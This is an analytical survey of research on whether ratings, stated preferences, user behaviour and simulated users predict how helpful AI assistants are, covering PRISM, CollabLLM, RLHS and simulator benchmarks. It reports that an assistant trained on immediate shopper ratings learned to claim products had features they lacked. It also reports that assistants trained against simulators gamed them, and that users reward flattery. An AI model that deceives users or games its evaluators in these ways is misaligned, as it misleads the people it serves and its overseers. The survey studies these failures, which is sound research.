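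Ratings fall somewhere between what users say they want and what they choose. A contractor who picks one letter over another makes a choice, but she doesn't have to send the letter, pay for it or live with the result. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) calls such ratings "contextual" preferences to avoid misusing the economists' term "revealed preferences".

### Stated priorities and ratings

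For PRISM, 1,500 people first took a survey in which they scored from 0 to 100 how important it was to them that an AI model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer. After the conversation, participants scored their favourite opening answer on the same qualities and reported how much each quality had mattered in their choice. Kirk and colleagues found that these two sets of scores mostly correlated strongly with each other, but correlated only weakly with the priorities from the survey.

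Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of the ratings to find out why. They first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting names and numbers as a sign of factual content. People who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded its textual sign any more than others did. The extra reward was indistinguishable from zero, at 0.08 points on the 100-point rating scale for a difference of one standard deviation in both the priority and the textual sign.

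The researchers then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that had written the answer. The extra reward rose to 0.93 points, so people who said they cared about creativity gave slightly higher ratings to models that others found creative. Their ratings therefore had some connection to their stated priorities, but it depended on how answers seemed to readers. Longer answers seemed more factual, but including more names and numbers made little difference. Nobody checked whether the facts were right, so a person who sincerely wants accuracy may still reward something else.

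More specific statements told more about people's later choices. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in later conversations. Even so, personal information of any kind improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people in general like. The gain from personal information may be small partly because six conversations are too few to learn much about one person's tastes.

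### Ratings, prices and behaviour

Two years later, 530 of these people returned for the *PRISM-X* experiment (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In each of four trials, they sent an opening message to four versions of Meta's Llama model and picked the best reply. They then talked to all four versions for at least two minutes in total, and ranked and rated the conversations. They also named the most they would pay for a week's subscription to each version, up to $10.

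The opening choices and the final rankings put the four models in the same order. A version trained on participants' own earlier ratings came first, and a version that received a written description of the user came last. This supports using single replies to predict how models will rank, although a random order of four models would match one time in 24, and the outcome was again the same people's opinion.

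Ratings and prices agreed on the favourite in 72.3% of cases. That is probably about as much agreement as such judgments allow, because even a person's ratings and rankings from the same trial agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time. The pricing method normally draws a random price and requires people to buy if their bid is at least that high, which removes any reason to misstate what the product is worth to them. Here nobody had to buy anything, so the bids, like the ratings, were only statements of preference.

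These explicit judgments agreed with people's behaviour, measured by which model they wrote to first and how much they wrote to each, only about 30% to 39% of the time. Random picks among four models would agree 25% of the time. The behaviour doesn't necessarily show which model people preferred, because participants had to talk to every model, and someone may write more to an assistant because it keeps misunderstanding her.

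### When more use means less value

The time people give up to use a product can be a misleading measure of what they value, though it might seem more reliable than a rating. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can happen even when a platform only wants to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

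In their model, a user views a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Her reflective self gets an average value v from each item while she is still interested, and gives up W, the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, she remains interested with probability q. Her impulsive self ignores all this. With probability p, an item appeals to it and she automatically moves on to the next one, even if her reflective self wants to stop.

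The reflective self decides whether to visit at all, and it correctly anticipates how long the impulsive self will keep her there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants, which is an assumption and not a finding. If she visits, the averages are

items viewed = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

net value = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

The first term in each line covers the items she wants, and the second covers those she views after she would rather have left. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.75, so that she wants four items on average and gains one unit from each. The platform can then change its content in different ways:

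| Content | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (p = 0) | 4 | 4 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.5) | 5 | 3 |
| Much more compulsive (p = 0.75) | 7 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 6/7) | 7 | 7 |

An A/B test that measures visit length would score the last two rows equally, although one is worth seven times as much to the user. If p rises above 0.8, visiting is no longer worthwhile, so the user stops coming and use drops from about eight items to none.

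Compulsive content isn't always bad in this model, because it may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that v rises with p, so that v equals 2 + p. At p = 0.5, she views five items and gets a net value of 5, both higher than with the original content. At p = 0.75, she views seven items, but the net value is back down to 4. More use is a good sign only up to a point, and the platform can't identify that point from the length of visits alone.

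Return visits are better evidence because the reflective self decides whether to return. But they show only that the user expects a value above zero. For example, the users in the last two rows of the table would both return.

The model suits a feed better than a chatbot. In a feed, the next video can start by itself, but a chatbot user has to write another message, which gives her a chance to stop. The model also doesn't fit the tenant, who continues only to get a usable letter. It fits character chatbots better, because people use them largely for enjoyment. In their live tests, Chai and Meta counted greater use of these chatbots as success.

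### Liking and wanting over four weeks

The model also leaves out habit, because it assumes that what a user views today doesn't change what she wants tomorrow. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that looked for such changes. For four weeks, 2,028 adults in the UK talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers altered the internal activity of a Llama model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship. They distinguished liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the desire to continue or repeat it.

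After the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the month, people with a warm version reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and they finished about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. But the warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health or to loneliness and social connection.

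First impressions therefore exaggerated the appeal of the warm versions, though people still found them more engaging than the cold versions at the end of the month. The wording of the question made more difference than its timing. People rated warm and cold versions as about equally helpful throughout the month, which fits the lack of any difference in wellbeing. A developer relying on ratings from one session would have had reason to pick a warm version only if those ratings measured engagement rather than helpfulness.

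The evidence on wanting is weaker, because most of it is also self-reported. The researchers measured behaviour by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant at the end of the study, and 44% did. The rate was highest for moderately warm versions but also high for the coldest ones, so the averages for warm and cold versions did not differ significantly. The researchers set the session schedule, so the trial can't show whether people would have returned more often on their own.

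Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less, which they see as a signal of dependency. That percentage means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this combination if liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. Comparing the warm and cold versions of the assistant is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern (p = 0.025).

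### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured a choice that could cost people money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone.

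People who talked to the AI rated their adviser as more trustworthy than people with human advisers did (5.64 against 4.35 out of 7), and also as more rational and more convincing. They donated £25.8 on average, compared with £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 without advice. None of the differences in donations is statistically significant, but the data are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by as much as about £8 or raising them by as much as about £3 relative to human advice.

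Participants may well have been right to rate the AI above the human advisers. It wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with about 65 for the humans, and more often gave facts and reasons. It also affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, and the humans did so in 47%, which may have helped its ratings. But when advisers suggested an amount, the averages were almost the same, £36.7 from the AI and £35.9 from the humans, so there was little reason to expect donations to differ, even though participants liked the AI more.

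The experiment is good evidence that a large gap in ratings doesn't have to produce a gap in behaviour. It can't show that people trusted the wrong adviser, because there is no correct amount to donate. It also suggests that testing a model on single messages can give a misleading picture of how it behaves in conversation. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, far more than it suggested to people in conversation.

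### Side-by-side choices and votes on real platforms

In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. They ranked the answers to each question by votes and asked language models to write answers for four levels of popularity. When asked for more popular answers, the models added explicit reasoning, but real answers with more votes tended to have more emotion and more memorable language. The researchers use "AI preference" to mean what models associate with popularity.

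They also had 100 people compare AI answers with real ones. In 134 comparisons, the annotators judged the AI answer less human-like 93.3% of the time, but chose it 60.4% of the time when asked which answer they would like or endorse. An answer evidently doesn't have to seem human to be chosen, though asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the replies.

The result doesn't show that AI answers would get more votes on Reddit, because nobody posted them there. The annotators had to read both answers, whereas a Reddit user may scroll past a careful explanation. Votes are also an imperfect measure of preference, since an answer that appears early has more time to collect them. The researchers also edited AI answers to resemble real ones more closely, and annotators chose these 67.4% of the time. The margins of error for the edited and unedited answers overlap, so it is unclear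 whether the editing helped.

### Whether to trust statements or choices

The case for relying on people's choices rather than their statements is that people describe themselves as they would like to be and often don't know what sways them. PRISM partly supports this, since people's stated priorities barely helped predict which answers they preferred. But judging statements by how well they predict choices assumes that the choices are right. A user who knows she falls for flattery might ask for frank answers. Her request would predict her ratings poorly, even though it would be a better guide than the ratings to what helps her.

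Users seem to reward flattery. In *PRISM-X*, users rated conversations about two points higher out of 100 for each additional point of sycophancy, which a language model scored on a ten-point scale, with length and several other traits held equal. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the experiments in which people preferred chatbots that took their side.

Users can say what they want when they are away from whatever tempts them, which is one reason to rely on their statements. These statements can also be stable. When participants in PRISM-X reread their own two-year-old descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected what they wanted. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half made changes when given the chance. A stable preference can also be too vague to use. Almost everyone wants factual answers, but a developer can't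 tell from that how much detail the tenant wants about deposit law.

Requiring people to give something up for a response improves their choice only if they know what they are getting. A tenant who pays for the confident letter shows that she expects it to work, but she knows no more about the deadline than a tenant who gives it a thumbs up. The requirement is more useful when people would otherwise answer casually or politely, because it gives them a reason to think before they reply.

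Developers can use both. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms could use even small amounts of additional data to learn what kind of content they are serving. In the numerical example, the platform could ask a few hundred users the next day whether they were glad they had spent the time. Their answers would probably separate the visits worth 7 from those worth 1, and the platform could then decide whether to treat longer visits as a good sign.

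## Training on whole conversations instead of single responses

Developers can measure how much single-response ratings miss by training one copy of a model on the ratings and another on the outcomes of whole conversations, then checking how much better the second copy does. If the ratings already reflect everything that affects the outcome, the second copy will do no better than the first. Knox and colleagues' theory predicts this result, because raters who judge a reply by regret have already taken the rest of the conversation into account.

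This works only if the two copies differ only in their training signal. If the second copy also learned from a stronger model's replies, part of its lead may come from those. A tie is harder to interpret than a lead, because outcomes can be too noisy to learn from. In the experiments described below, language models or reward models replaced human raters during training, so a lead shows what those models miss and only suggests that people would miss it too.

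### How CollabLLM scores a reply

Wu and colleagues built CollabLLM to score each reply by how the conversation is likely to end. For every candidate reply, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) plays the user and continues the conversation with the assistant for two more turns. This simulation runs three times because the conversation could go several ways. The researchers give the model the user's goal, such as the article the user has in mind, but instruct it to start with vague requests and make occasional mistakes.

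Each continued conversation then gets a score:

score = success - min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Success measures how close the result is to a known good answer, for instance by running a program's tests. Tokens are the word fragments that the user reads and writes, and λ is the penalty for each one, 0.0005 for programming. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A conversation that produces a correct program after 1,200 tokens, with an engagement rating of 0.5, scores 1 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9.

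PARADISE estimates its weights from users' satisfaction, but here the researchers chose the weights themselves. With these weights, a wrong program can score higher than a correct one. For example, a wrong program that takes 400 tokens and has an engagement rating of 0.8 scores 0.6, while a correct program that takes 2,000 tokens and has an engagement rating of 0.5 scores 0.5.

A reply's value is the average of its three scores. One version of the training, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of replies to the same message to make the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one, without a separate reward model. The higher-scoring reply then stays in the conversation, and the process repeats at the next turn.

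In one example, a simulated user asks for a function that uses the Python library NLTK to tokenise a text file, or split it into words. The untrained model immediately writes a complete function, which also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words such as "the", although the user didn't ask for this. The user objects later, but the final program is still wrong. CollabLLM instead asks which tokeniser to use, how to handle errors and whether NLTK is installed, and its final program passes every test.

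Wu and colleagues compared scores for the two opening replies, a guess and a question. A language model that judged helpfulness rated the guess higher. When success was measured immediately after the replies, both scored zero, because the guess had produced a wrong program and the question hadn't yet led to one. The multi-turn score was much higher for the question once it covered two or three further turns.

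The helpfulness judge's preference partly reflects its instructions to give low scores to replies that lack key information for solving the problem, as clarifying questions nearly always do. A programmer might have noticed that the function discards words and preferred the question, but no human raters compared the two replies.

### What looking ahead added

Wu and colleagues compared CollabLLM with Llama-3.1-8B, the model it started from, and with Llama-3.1-8B instructed to ask questions. Simulated users worked with all three on documents, programs and mathematics problems.

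| | Plain model | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target article (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Documents: thousands of tokens per conversation | 2.49 | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Documents: interactivity (0 to 100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

On average, CollabLLM's task results were 18.5% better than those of the model told to ask questions. In mathematics, it solved 33 of 200 problems instead of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The improvement across all three tasks is more convincing than any single result. The jump in interactivity means less, because the training score already rewarded engagement and the judge's instructions largely equated interactivity with asking relevant questions.

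None of these figures isolates the effect of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues prepared training conversations that contained replies by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, so CollabLLM may have improved partly by imitating those replies.

In a further experiment on documents, Wu and colleagues trained versions of the model on three immediate rewards: a language model's rating of helpfulness, similarity to the target article, and the full scoring formula without any simulated turns. All three led to less accurate documents, longer conversations and lower interactivity than training on the multi-turn score. The third comparison is the most informative because only the simulated turns differ. It is good evidence that looking ahead helped, at least with simulated users and on this one task. The experiment is weaker evidence about human ratings, because the helpfulness ratings came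 from a language model.

### Writing with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues also had 201 crowd workers write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Each worker exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant, rated the interaction after every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Workers also spent 10.4% less time with it than with the plain model, or about three minutes less in a half-hour session. Of the workers who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the plain model.

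The plain model's ratings fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while those of the other two assistants rose. If the study had stopped after three turns, CollabLLM would have looked less impressive. One worker complained that the plain model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", which may bother people more the longer it goes on.

People in the study liked CollabLLM and worked faster with it, but the study left out the versions trained on immediate rewards, so its results don't show that outcome training beats training on ratings. The workers also judged their own documents, and no outside reader checked whether the better-rated ones were better.

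### Labels from the next exchange

Zhang and colleagues looked only one exchange ahead in their experiment on clarifying questions, in which the models always asked a question. The researchers also trained models that could either ask or answer.

For these models, they ranked a direct answer alongside the candidate questions, again by how many simulated users ended up with the answer they wanted. The direct answer won ties, so a question justified the extra turn only if it helped more users than the direct answer did, even if only one more.

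After this training, the version based on Llama 2 asked a question for 56% of queries and scored 24.3 on F1, up from 21.3. The model that always asked scored 32.8. Asking at random at the same 56% rate scored 23.4, so learning when to ask added only 0.9 points. The models evidently learned to ask useful questions from the next exchange's labels, but learned much less about when a question was worth asking.

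### Ratings before and after the outcome

Another way to account for consequences is to let raters see them before rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared immediate ratings with hindsight ratings for a shopping assistant. The assistant could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. For example, a shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, and then choose one of three or buy nothing.

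The researchers measured utility, the actual benefit of the decision. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores -1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 and the shopper pays $1,250 for another suitable one, the utility is 0.8.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and chose between the assistants of two stores. It made one set of choices right after the conversation and purchase decision, and another after it also learned whether the product had the required feature. Training on the immediate choices raised satisfaction but pushed utility below zero, because the assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Training on the choices made in hindsight raised both satisfaction and utility.

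Liang and colleagues then tested the two trained assistants with 200 people, who rated their satisfaction before and after learning what they had bought.

| | Trained on immediate choices | Trained on hindsight choices |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

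People rated the two assistants almost equally before learning the outcome, but very differently afterwards. Their immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the assistant trained on hindsight choices, but not for the other assistant. This fits the harmful form of Goodhart's law.

The experiment is more about when raters judge a conversation than how much of it they see, because both kinds of label covered the whole conversation. The shopping task also made deception easy, since shoppers couldn't check a false claim about resolution. A contractor with the product list could have caught it immediately.

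How well a language model can replace human raters also matters. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues gave ten of the training scenarios to 30 people each, and in all ten the majority chose the same store as the model. That is encouraging, but ten matches are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals.

The researchers used simulated outcomes because waiting for real ones is slow and could expose people to harm. A simulated outcome may be wrong, but the assistant can't change it by describing a product more favourably, as it can with a rater's own forecast.

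Liang and colleagues also calculate how far hindsight has to reach. Suppose that each step after the conversation is worth between 0 and 1 to the user, and that each later step counts 90% as much as the one before, so that the total can't exceed 10. If a rater sees N steps, the comparison between two assistants can be wrong by at most

0.9^(N+1)/(1 - 0.9)

This limit falls from 9 with no hindsight beyond the first step to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.13 after 40. Short hindsight is enough when consequences come quickly, as with a television that lacks a feature, but for the tenant, the most important consequence may come months later.

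### The same judges for one reply and for five turns

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, compared the two kinds of training under more similar conditions. They trained copies of a small model with the same algorithm, scoring instructions and pair of language-model judges. One copy read the beginning of a real conversation and wrote the next reply, which the judges scored. The other copies each held conversations of up to five turns with a simulated user, and the judges scored each whole conversation.

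The result depended on the simulated user. Three of the simulators were ordinary language models told to play a user. Such models tend to be more cooperative and orderly than real people, as *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) also notes. A fourth was trained on real users' messages.

The researchers first had each copy of the model write the last reply in 1,024 real conversations and checked the replies against a list of requirements. The copy trained on single replies beat the copies trained with role-playing simulators in 57% to 63% of comparisons. It tied with the copy trained with the more realistic simulator, winning 49.3% of comparisons. This test favours single-reply training because both involve writing one reply to a fixed conversation history.

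Whole-conversation training had a better chance to show an advantage in conversations with simulated users. The copy trained with the realistic simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 higher than the single-reply copy, whichever of five simulators played the user. This advantage was small, so single-reply scores seem to have missed little that these judges valued. The judges of whole conversations knew the user's overall goal. If they also knew it when they scored single replies, they had information that contractors usually lack, so ordinary ratings might miss more.

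In one study, 283 people wrote with two assistants side by side and picked the better reply at each turn. They chose the copy trained with the realistic simulator over the untrained model 58.1% of the time, which shows that training on whole conversations can also improve single-response ratings. The study didn't include the copy trained on single replies, so it can't show which kind of training people would prefer.

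### Better scores at reading minds

Instead of training on outcomes, developers could improve an assistant's theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. This skill seems likely to produce good outcomes. For example, it might help an assistant realise that the tenant hasn't mentioned everything about the damage. Benchmarks usually test theory of mind with short stories and multiple-choice questions, such as where a character will look for an object that someone has moved.

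Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, tested whether raising a model's scores on such benchmarks also improves its conversations. The predictor in this study is a benchmark score, not a human rating. The researchers applied four methods that had raised these scores to Llama-3.1-8B, and three of the four to GPT-4o. Two of the methods were based on prompts and two on further training.

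In simulated conversations about exam questions, the overall share of correct answers changed by -1.8 to +0.25 percentage points. No method significantly improved results on these questions or on CollabLLM's document and programming tasks. Emotional support improved a little. On one set of counselling conversations, GPT-4o's average score rose from 7.37 to as much as 7.58, and empathy improved significantly. Further training worsened some of Llama's scores for ethical conduct.

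One hundred people then discussed a personal problem, such as a job crisis, over three rounds and ranked the versions' replies in each round. They barely agreed on which version was best. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. People may have wanted different things from the conversation, or the changes may have been too small to notice. Either way, the exam gains predicted users' experience poorly. Human ratings might have predicted it better, but the study didn't test that.

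### Gaming the simulated user

A model trained against a simulated user can learn what works on the simulator without becoming more useful to people. In an experiment by Suh and colleagues, training with the simplest role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 in conversations with that simulator. In conversations with the more realistic simulator, its score rose only from 60.9 to 72.9. Real people preferred it to the untrained model in 50.6% of comparisons, not a detectable improvement.

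CollabLLM also learned from a role-playing simulator, yet people preferred it to the plain model. The difference may come from its training on GPT-4o's replies, its larger size, or its score, which compared results with a known good answer. Suh and colleagues' judges had no such answer. A simulated user is probably harder to exploit when the score depends on something outside the conversation, such as whether a program runs. Engagement scores lack such a check, so an assistant can earn a high score from a language-model judge by asking many questions.

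### The cost and noise of outcomes

Real users would avoid this problem, but Wu and colleagues paid $10 per conversation, and conversations averaged 28 minutes. Simulations are cheaper, but with CollabLLM's settings, scoring one reply still requires generating up to twelve more messages, because each of the three continuations has up to two turns of two messages each.

Outcomes also depend on many things besides the reply. Suppose that conversations succeed 60% of the time when the AI asks a question and 50% of the time when it guesses. If a developer runs one conversation after each reply and ignores ties, guessing looks better 40% of the time. With three conversations after each, it still looks better 37% of the time. A reliable test would take almost 400 conversations of each kind.

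Training on thousands of pairs can average out these errors, but not a preference for the guess that raters share, such as the one in the deposit example. Ratings can still be the better training signal if their bias is small and outcomes are scarce. For example, a developer may learn more from 100,000 slightly biased ratings than from 1,000 outcomes.

### When questions become a nuisance

An assistant that learns to ask questions may ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the plain model. But it also asked on about 28% of the clear ones, compared with about 10% for the plain model.

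The crowd workers noticed this too. One complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already provided. The model that was only prompted to ask questions was worse, and one worker said it repeated the same questions "over and over". The reported time savings imply that people took about 6% longer with this model than with the plain one. Training on outcomes therefore produced better questions than prompting did, but CollabLLM still asked some unnecessary ones.

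CollabLLM's length penalty and Zhang and colleagues' rule that direct answers win ties both discourage needless questions, but neither measures how annoyed a person is. CollabLLM's simulated user was told to provide the details the assistant asked for, whereas the tenant might close the window after the third question.

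## Simulated users and the design of interactive evaluations

Records of past conversations can't show how a user would have answered a question that the assistant never asked. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post, argues that this is why researchers still need simulated users. A simulator can respond to any reply, and researchers can use it to run the same conversation many times. The results are useful only if assistants that do well with the simulator also do well with people.

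### How a user simulator works

Most simulators are ordinary language models with a long prompt that describes a persona, a goal, and facts the assistant doesn't have at the start. For the tenant, these facts might be the $1,200 deposit, the broken blind and her wish for a letter she would be willing to send. The prompt also includes instructions for revealing them, for instance by starting with a vague request. In a travel-planning test that the blog post describes, the simulated user wanted a two-person trip to two cities in New York, liked Mexican and Indian food, and had $6,300 to spend.

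A stopping rule ends the conversation when the simulated user reaches its goal, runs out of turns or gives up. In the travel test, the simulated user graded every action from 1 to 5 for progress, and these grades determined when it gave up. After the conversation ends, a program compares the result with a known answer, or another language model rates it.

Each of these settings can change which assistant does best. If the simulated tenant mentions the blind in her first message, the assistant gains nothing by asking about damage. If she never loses patience, an assistant can ask twelve questions without penalty. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulators follow their instructions, since some leak information, invent facts or stop early. One simulated phone customer gave his name in his opening message without being asked. A simulator can follow every instruction and still behave unlike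 a person, so researchers also have to compare it with real users.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, used a simulator to test what happens when users don't state everything at once. They split each of 600 complete requests from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one request, the assistant must work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight.

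GPT-4o-mini played the user. It chose which piece of the request to reveal next, at most one per turn, and rephrased it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or when no pieces were left. For comparison, the assistant also received the original request in one message and, separately, all the pieces in one list.

The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each request ten times. When the models received the pieces of a request as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance on average, so the rewording did little harm. When they received one piece at a time, they lost 39%. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote correct database queries 93% of the time from the full request and 46% of the time when it received the pieces one by one.

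Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each request, Laban and Hayashi compared a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten runs with its 10th-percentile score. Splitting the requests lowered the 90th-percentile score by 16% but more than doubled the gap. The models could often still do the task, but they tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and build on their own mistakes. Repeating all the pieces in a final message raised GPT-4o's average from 59% to 77%, still below the 93% it reached with full requests.

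These are test scores, not human ratings, but they show how well a single-turn measure can predict how models rank in longer conversations. On the five tasks that all 15 models attempted, the rank correlation between models' average scores on full requests and their average scores on split requests is about 0.90. Among the seven models in the middle of the full-request ranking, it is about 0.1. As with the assistants in the simulated kitchen, a measure can separate weak models from strong ones but fail to rank similar models.

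Newer work suggests that the drop is avoidable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) repeated the test with assistants that search for documents before answering. The assistants still did worse when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-turn performance. With some search methods, merging the conversation into one request eliminated the gap.

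*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to wait to answer while information was missing, then respond as they would have to the full request. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, though the test had only about 100 requests per task. The 39% figure describes models available in early 2025 and may therefore not apply to current ones.

### Do simulated users give the same results as people?

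In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) checked whether conversations with simulated users rank assistants in the same order as conversations with people. They had 107 crowd workers hold 909 conversations with nine assistants to solve a maths problem or write a document. The workers rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Simulated users then did the same tasks with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations.

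The researchers averaged the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or type of document, which gave 27 data points for each kind of task. With a simple prompt, the rank correlation between simulated and human results was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of each user, with details such as message length and feedback style, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

The higher figures may be inflated, because GPT-4o wrote the profiles from the real conversations that the simulator was meant to match. A company testing a new product wouldn't have such conversations. For documents, people also gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings, so much of the agreement may come from identifying the two weak ones.

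Researchers have also compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A simulated customer asks the agent to change a flight or return an order, and a program then checks the company's database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

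| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial were similarly easier to help than people.

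More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate people were not either, and the agent did worse with them than with real people. Zhou and colleagues think these models struggled to follow complicated instructions. That might explain why a simulator trained on real messages worked well in Suh and colleagues' writing experiment but similar ones did badly here.

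People's judgments of whether the agent had succeeded often differed from the results of the database check. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successes, and 33% of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the check misses much of what users care about. But neither measure is fully reliable. The check has known errors and can reject a valid solution, while a customer can't see the database and may believe that the agent booked the right flight when it didn't.

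Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran 18 of the shopping tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the users. They chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, from those the agent never completed with a simulated user to those it always completed, which set the average success rate with simulated users at 50%. The average with American users was close to that, at 45.2%, but within each difficulty level the two rates differed by 15 points on average.

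Part of that gap comes from the selection method. The researchers set each task's difficulty from only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails all five about a third of the time. Some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed all five runs by chance, which helps explain why people succeeded on 30.8% of them. Chance is a less likely explanation for the tasks that succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but only 39.0% with people, although there were only three such tasks.

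The simulator also hides differences between users. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, it succeeded on 52.1% of tasks with the first group and 33.4% with the second. Changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's overall success rate by up to nine percentage points, so the result from a single simulator can be arbitrary.

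The people in both studies were acting out written instructions, which is also artificial. In a sample of 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62% of the failures to the user, compared with 40% in simulation. Some of these users may have overlooked a detail in their script. The tenant can also leave out facts that matter, but not because she misread a script.

A simulator that raises every assistant's success rate by the same amount would still rank them correctly. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether the increase is equal across assistants, because each compared simulated users with people on only one agent. SimulatorArena, which included nine assistants, is better evidence. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

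### Ratings from a broader group of people

Researchers can also have many people hold real conversations and rate them on several qualities. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (ICLR 2026) presents the DIVERSE framework, in which 21,352 people in Britain and the United States compared pairs of models, 27 in all, on five dimensions. Another version of the paper (2026) calls the framework HUMAINE and reports 23,404 participants and 28 models.

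The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity, location and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. For example, over-55s might be 35% of adults but only 15% of participants. If 45% of over-55s and 60% of younger people prefer assistant A, its overall share is 57.8% before weighting and 54.8% after.

Age divided participants' preferences more than any other characteristic. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 97% probability of being the overall favourite, though this figure doesn't measure the size of its lead. Participants called more ties on trust, ethics and safety than on task performance, possibly because an ordinary conversation seldom gives a user much evidence about an assistant's safety.

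This method gives first-person ratings of whole conversations from a known population, which neither contractors nor Arena's self-selected voters provide. It can show which assistant older people prefer, but to learn which one helps them more, researchers would also have to measure what participants achieved.

### Judges that try the product

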